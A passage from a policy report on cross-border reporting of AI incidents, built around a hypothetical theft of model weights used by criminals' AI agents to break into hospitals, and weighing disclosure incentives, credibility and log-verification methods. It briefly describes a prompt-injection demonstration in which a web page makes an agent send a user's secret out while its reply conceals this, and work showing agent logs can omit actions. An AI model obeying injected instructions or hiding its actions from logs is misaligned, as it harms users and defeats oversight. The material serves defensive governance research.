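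- The criminals' agents reach D's hospital at hour 30, C's at hour 36 and B's at hour 42, through the same flaw in their records software. Some of the traffic comes from rented servers in A.
- A hospital notices a break-in after six hours, or after two if it has had a warning.
- Technical traces from one hospital let another block or expel the agents within two hours of receiving them.
- Without a framework, the developer tells nobody outside until the attacks reach the news at hour 54, and its government calls B six hours later. D's traces take 12 hours to reach B and C through informal contacts.
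- With a framework, all four states take part and follow the rules. The developer has four hours to report to A's government, which then has four hours to notify an international office. Relaying any message takes the office one hour, and passing it to hospitals takes each government another. A victim shares its traces within an hour of noticing the attack.

| Hour | Without a framework | With a framework |
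|---|---|---|
| 0 | Criminals copy the weights | Criminals copy the weights |
| 8 | Developer confirms the theft and keeps quiet | Developer confirms the theft, which meets gate 3 |
| 12 | – | Developer reports to A's government |
| 16–18 | – | A notifies the office, and the warning reaches B, C and D, then their hospitals |
| 30 | Agents enter D's hospital | Agents enter D's hospital |
| 32–35 | – | D's hospital notices, and its traces reach the hospitals in B and C |
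| 36 | D's hospital notices; agents enter C's | Agents enter C's hospital |
| 37 | – | C's hospital expels the agents, and B's finishes its defences |
| 42 | C's hospital notices; agents enter B's | Agents fail to enter B's hospital |
| 48 | B's hospital notices, and officials suspect A; D's traces arrive | – |
| 54 | The attacks reach the news, and the developer tells A's government | – |
| 60 | A tells B about the theft | – |

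With the framework, the agents still get into D's hospital, but the staff notice four hours sooner. The agents are in C's hospital for one hour and never get into B's. B also learns of the theft 25 hours before the agents try its hospital. Without the framework, B's officials spend 12 hours looking at unexplained traffic from a rival's servers. The early notice would give B a reason to ask questions before retaliating, though it would not prove A's innocence, because a government planning an attack could invent a theft as cover.

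These results depend heavily on the developer noticing the theft. If the developer were as slow as OpenAI was after the Hugging Face attack, the first useful message would come from D. Its traces would go out at hour 37 and reach the other hospitals at hour 39, and B's defences would be ready at hour 41, one hour before the agents arrived. In this example, quick sharing among victims is enough to protect B's hospital, but B still needs the developer's report to understand what happened.

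If the criminals attacked all three hospitals at hour 30, D's traces would arrive too late to keep them out. A warning about the theft would still help the staff notice the attack sooner. A direct line between A and B could give B that warning at hour 16, an hour earlier than the international office could. But the line would not carry D's traces, and D would hear nothing unless A chose to call.

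The least certain assumption is that A's government would report the theft on time. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model, so reporting the theft would alert every foreign intelligence service to a stolen copy worth finding. A might prefer to recover the copy first, in which case it would still be searching when the agents in this example reached D.

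## Secrecy, rivalry and verification

If A's government kept the theft secret while it searched for the copy, it would be failing the hospitals but not acting irrationally, because reporting is certain to do a government some harm, while silence harms it only if somebody exposes it. If a government does report, a rival has good reason to doubt the message.

### When disclosure pays

A simple condition shows how these costs interact. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities for real incidents. Disclosure pays when

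B + qD > L + P

- B is the gain from a joint response, such as help in containing an agent.
- q is the chance that somebody discovers the incident anyway.
- D is the cost of exposed concealment.
- L is the value of the secrets that a report reveals.
- P is the penalty for admitting the incident.

A party that reports ends up with B − L − P. One that stays silent loses D if exposed, which happens with probability q, so its average loss is qD. Reporting is therefore the better choice when B + qD > L + P. With B = 3, D = 10, L = 5 and P = 2, this becomes 3 + 10q > 7, so q must exceed 0.4. A government that puts its chance of exposure at one in three would stay silent, even though a joint response would help it.

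Changing the rules can lower that threshold. It would fall to 0.2 if either liability protection removed P or technical help raised B to 5, and to 0.1 if a shorter message reduced L to 2. Soviet leaders in 1986 faced a high q because other countries could measure the radiation, and South Africa incurred a high P in travel bans after it reported Omicron.

For a near miss with no victim, q is close to zero, so B alone has to outweigh L and P. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, argues that voluntary systems are unlikely to persuade developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputation, and that governments will have to require some disclosure. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) would combine compulsory reports of high-risk incidents with liability protection for good-faith reporters. Both ideas could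 work inside one country, but nobody can compel reports between rival states, so an agreement between them has to reduce the drawbacks of reporting or increase its benefits.

The condition also treats the choice as final, but a government can stay silent at first and admit the incident later if investigators get close. That makes waiting attractive, which is a good reason for a deadline. A company and its government may also weigh the same incident differently. The company might fear a lawsuit most, while the government fears retaliation, so either could block a report that the other wanted to send.

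### Why B may not believe A

Suppose A tells B that the hospital intrusion was an accident. B's officials start from an even chance that it was. Honest senders always call an accident an accident, but a government that ordered an attack has an obvious motive to say the same. If attackers make the claim 80% of the time, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the probability of an accident after the message:

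(0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.56

The message has raised B's belief in an accident only from 50% to 56%. If the agreement requires supporting evidence that attackers can produce only 10% of the time, the 0.8 becomes 0.1 and B's belief rises to 91%. The gap is wider when B is more suspicious to begin with. If B had started with a 20% belief in an accident, the bare claim would raise it to 24% and the claim with evidence to 71%.

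Demanding evidence can also make honest senders with poor logs look like attackers. Suppose only 60% of honest senders can produce evidence. Unsupported claims then come from the other 40% and from 70% of attackers (the 80% who claim an accident minus the 10% who do so with evidence). Such a claim lowers B's belief that the sender is honest from 50% to 36%.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that an arms control agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating without giving the inspecting side too great a military advantage, and that often no level of access does both. According to the paper, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein's government. Iraq had no banned weapons programme to hide, but the obstruction made it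 look guilty and contributed to the 2003 war.

An incident report concerns one event and is less intrusive than a weapons inspection, but the same tension applies because the evidence that would persuade B, such as the agent's instructions and the record of its actions, is also what A would least like a rival to read.

### What a report gives away

| Content of the report | What a rival could learn | Main barrier to sharing |
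|---|---|---|
| How the agent got out and broke in | How capable the model is at hacking, and where its safeguards fail | Trade secrets |
| Which software flaw it used | A working attack on anyone who has not fixed the flaw | Security rules and agreements with the software's maker |
| How a thief reached the model weights | A route into the developer's systems | Trade secrets, and sometimes a police investigation |
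| What task the system had, and for whom | Military or intelligence use | Classification |

Even allies hesitate to share some incident data. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) lists detailed reports of cyber incidents at frontier companies among the items that require the most trust to share, because a leak could make it easier to steal a model. It concludes that the international network of safety institutes is not yet the best place to share these reports, but that less detailed versions might be acceptable.

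Officials and companies also face legal limits on what they can share. An American official needs authority to release classified information to a foreign government, and getting it takes time even when everyone agrees that a warning is sensible. Federal employees can be prosecuted for disclosing a company's trade secrets without legal authority. A company has to take reasonable steps to keep its trade secrets confidential, so sending raw logs abroad without a confidentiality agreement could weaken its legal protection. Governments and developers could clear a short list of facts for release in advance so that they do not have to seek permission during an incident.

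Commercial secrecy can also prevent verification altogether. In the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Disagreements between governments over biodefence and export controls were also obstacles, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. AI developers would probably raise the same concern about trade secrets if inspectors asked to see their training code.

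### Proving a claim without revealing everything

Six remedies could reduce what a report gives away or make it easier to believe.

| Remedy | What it can prove | What it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal message template | Only that the sender made the claim | The agreed fields |
| Cryptographic commitment to logs | That nobody changed the entries after a certain time | Almost nothing until the sender opens an entry |
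| Trusted third party | That somebody with access checked the claim | The evidence to the third party, and a summary to the rival |
| Anonymised pooling | That similar events have happened, if somebody checks the reports | Patterns, and sometimes the sender's identity |
| Secure joint inspection | The answers to questions agreed beforehand | Whatever the inspectors see and remember |
| Independent monitoring | That some activity took place, whatever the sender claims | A steady supply of clues about the sender's computing |

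A **minimal template** is the quickest to adopt. A's duty officer would fill in the time, the affected addresses, whether the agent was still active and how to block it. The form would leave out the model's name, its instructions and the method of escape. B could use this information to protect other hospitals and test for itself whether the suggested block worked. But the form would give B little evidence that the break-in was an accident.

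A **cryptographic commitment** can support that claim without publishing the whole log. It works in four steps:

1. While the agent runs, software turns each log entry, with a random number added, into a short fingerprint. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters the entry, and the random number stops outsiders from guessing the text.
2. The software combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results, until one fingerprint covers the whole log. The developer regularly deposits that fingerprint with an outside body.
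3. After the incident, the developer shows B only the entries about the hospital, with the few fingerprints that link them to the total.
4. B recalculates the total and compares it with the deposit.

*Right to History* (2026) notes that browsers already rely on such logs to check the certificates that identify websites, and that a log of 80 million events needs only about three kilobytes of proof. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents and lets the owner disclose events one at a time. The deposit has to be outside the developer's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that outsiders must still trust the operator if the operator alone runs the log.

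A perfectly preserved log can still be incomplete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log lists three emails while the mail server recorded four. The signature is valid but covers only what the log contains. Zhao proves, under stated assumptions, that no check of the operator's own records can establish that every action complied with a rule, because the same records would exist if the operator had left out a violation. Zhao also cites an experiment in which a log kept outside the agent's software caught all 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while fingerprinting the log kept by that software caught none.

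The remedy is a second record-keeper, such as a network gateway that all the agent's traffic must pass through. In the hospital case, a cloud company in A could keep that record, but B might suspect the company of obeying A's government. B fully trusts only the hospital's own logs. It could use them to disprove a claim that the agent touched only one server, but not to find out what the agent did outside the hospital or why A's developer launched it.

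*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a prototype that runs an AI agent inside a protected computing environment and records each message before the agent can send it. In a demonstration with made-up data, a web page tricks the agent into sending a user's secret to an outside address. The agent's answer to the user mentions only opening hours, but the system has already recorded the outgoing request. Its report identifies the malicious instruction as the cause and leaves out the secret. Such a report is close to what an incident notification needs, but a demonstration with a cooperative operator does not show that the design would withstand a hostile state.

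All of these logs have to exist before the incident. After an agent has escaped, a developer cannot backdate a fingerprint, and a log started then is weak evidence of what happened. Two governments therefore cannot improvise this kind of evidence during a crisis as they could a phone call.

A **trusted third party** could read the full log and tell B only whether it supports A's account. International bodies already handle secrets in a similar way. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that states often want to report other states' violations but hold back to protect their intelligence sources. According to a summary of the article, its study of known nuclear proliferation cases found that member states shared more after the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence. Sharing intelligence also gave those states subtle influence over the agency. An AI body that relied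 on American or Chinese evidence could have the same problem. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) accepts that intelligence sharing carries risks for intelligence agencies and verification bodies, but considers it critical to effective verification.

No existing office has the technical staff, the security and the trust of both Washington and Beijing that this role would require. A neutral government might eventually set one up, but it would have to convince each side that the other's spies had not infiltrated the office.

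**Anonymised pooling** suits near misses better than emergencies. Each company sends a report to a shared body, which removes names, groups similar events and publishes the patterns. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among the priorities considered in *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The paper recommends removing identifying details, limiting access by tier and protecting good-faith reporters from liability. Employees of a company that sells AI security services co-wrote the paper, but this recommendation has support well beyond that company.

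Anonymity would give little protection in frontier AI because there are so few developers. A description of an unusually capable agent might identify its maker at once. In an emergency, anonymity would also withhold the information B needed most, the sender's name. The pool would hold every member's embarrassing failures in one place, and Gekker and colleagues warn that operators should protect it as a high-value target.

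In a **secure joint inspection**, experts from both sides would examine the evidence together:

1. They agree on a few questions, such as whether anyone told the agent to attack the hospital.
2. The developer loads the relevant logs onto an isolated computer that both sides have checked.
3. The experts run agreed searches, without taking copies or devices out of the room.
4. They release only the answers, with any disagreement noted.

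B would learn more from this than from a summary, because its own experts would have seen the records. B still could not be sure that the developer had loaded every log. The inspectors would also remember what they saw. The arrangement might take weeks to negotiate if the two governments had not agreed on it beforehand.

Independent monitoring does not rely on the honesty of the state or lab sharing the data. It can use satellites, electricity meters or devices attached to the cables between chips. However, the information it collects can serve other purposes. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives the example of a state that must reveal the locations of its military bases to prove that they do not hold a particular weapon, which helps a future enemy find targets. Data on when a developer's chips are busy might reveal when it is preparing a new model.

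### How ready the technology is

Most research on AI verification is about how to verify limits on training large models, not how to explain an incident. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways of checking compliance, based on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts. One relies on security features in AI chips, and two rely on external devices that record network traffic or physical signals such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative.

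The maturity ratings below come from these two studies. The last column applies the methods to the hospital case.

| Method | Maturity | Main weakness | Use after the hospital break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Deployable now | Labour-intensive, with gaps between visits | Experts could read surviving logs |
| Cloud companies' records | Deployable now | Miss developers' own data centres | Could show who rented a server |
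| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection | Cannot by itself tell AI training from other heavy computing | Almost none, as one agent uses too little power |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Need little new technology | Depend on how many people know and whether they talk | Could reveal an order to attack |
| Network taps and physical sensors | Need research and testing | Vulnerable to evasion until researchers solve open problems | Taps might record the agent's traffic |
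| Secure areas on AI chips | Need research for this purpose | Attackers have repeatedly broken similar protections | Could show which software ran |
| On-chip metering and proof of training | Need research | No system ready for treaty use | Little, as they measure training |
| Joint government approval of training runs | Speculative | No prototype | None |

Ansari finds that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. On-chip metering, for example, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Software that recognises AI training from a data centre's activity reached 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise their work, which rivals would be the most likely to do.

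Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, because they argue that governments can often make up for missing technology by allowing more physical access. This is technically sound, but rivals are reluctant to grant such access. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assesses only technical feasibility and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, so a government might still reject a method that the paper rates favourably.

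Small incidents are also hard to verify. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of advanced chips over several months, and an escaped agent may need only a tiny fraction of that. They think staff-based methods are unlikely to be robust for small uses of a frontier model because few people need to know about them. A small use could also fall within a power sensor's margin of error. Chip features and network taps might catch it, but they are still immature. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect raw evidence from outside the chips, so the two sides don't have to trust the same processor. The method is not designed to find undeclared computers.

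Better technology may not end the argument over how much checking is enough. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, rather than technical findings. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. He expects a similar cycle in AI, in which a state limits access because it fears spying, its rival still has doubts and asks for more, and better analysis lets the rival extract more secrets from whatever access it gets.

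Daley proposes designing each channel so that the inspected side can check what the other collected and kept. He concedes that nobody has shown this to work against a state. His main example is an agreement to give advance notice of large training runs, which would require continuous access. A report about one past incident should be easier to limit, because both sides can name the server, the hours and the questions in advance.

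### Military AI

Civilian rules tend to exclude the uses of AI that could cause the most dangerous incidents. For example, the EU AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. According to *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), states also have strategic reasons to hide the tasks, data and models they use in diplomatic and security work, so the most consequential uses are the least visible.

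In the disclosure condition, L is higher when the incident involves a military system. If L were 12 and the other numbers stayed the same, q would have to exceed 1.1, which is impossible, so staying silent would be the better choice even if discovery were certain. But B can also be higher, because a timely message might prevent a war. If B rose to 10, the threshold would return to 0.4. Johnson's message about the aircraft he sent towards the USS Liberty fits this pattern. Soviet ships could see the flights, a misunderstanding would have been very harmful, and the message revealed little about American capabilities.

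Secrecy inside governments makes such a message harder to prepare. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* examined oversight bodies in six democracies and found that at most one could lawfully receive a notice about a particular autonomous cyber operation within 72 hours. The laws that give these bodies access to secrets often exclude ongoing operations. If a government cannot tell its own cleared legislators about an operation, its officials will probably need special approval from its leaders before they tell a rival.

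A warning could implicate the state that gives it, as Russia's NotPetya attack shows. The attack caused an estimated $10 billion in damage across 65 countries, according to the same paper. An early warning would have helped the other victims disconnect their systems, but to give a useful one, Russia would have had to reveal knowledge of an attack it denied. The operators of an AI agent that spread beyond its intended target would face the same problem.

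Verification is also weaker for military AI than for missiles. Arms control inspectors can count launchers and compare physical measurements with agreed standards, but examining a drone may not show them how its software would behave. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no comparable way to detect a harmful AI outcome before it happens, and methods for reading a model's inner workings do not yet give conclusive evidence.

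Leaving military AI out of an incident agreement would make the agreement easier to sign, but a government could then call any embarrassing system military to avoid reporting it. The exclusion could also expose the secrets it was meant to protect. If a state reliably reported civilian incidents, a rival might infer from its silence about a new intrusion that a military or intelligence agency was responsible.

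A better trigger for reporting would be the incident's effects, regardless of who owned the system. State A could tell State B that a system under A's jurisdiction had entered a hospital network without A's authorisation, and explain how to block it, without saying whether a company or an army operated the system. The 1971 agreement's duty to report "unexplained" nuclear incidents is a useful precedent.

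B would find such a message hard to believe, because A could easily send a false one and a military would rarely open its logs to support it. B would have to rely on what it could observe. A's account would become more plausible if the block worked, the traffic stopped and no other hospital came under attack, but B still could not be certain, because an attacker who had already got what it wanted could stop too.
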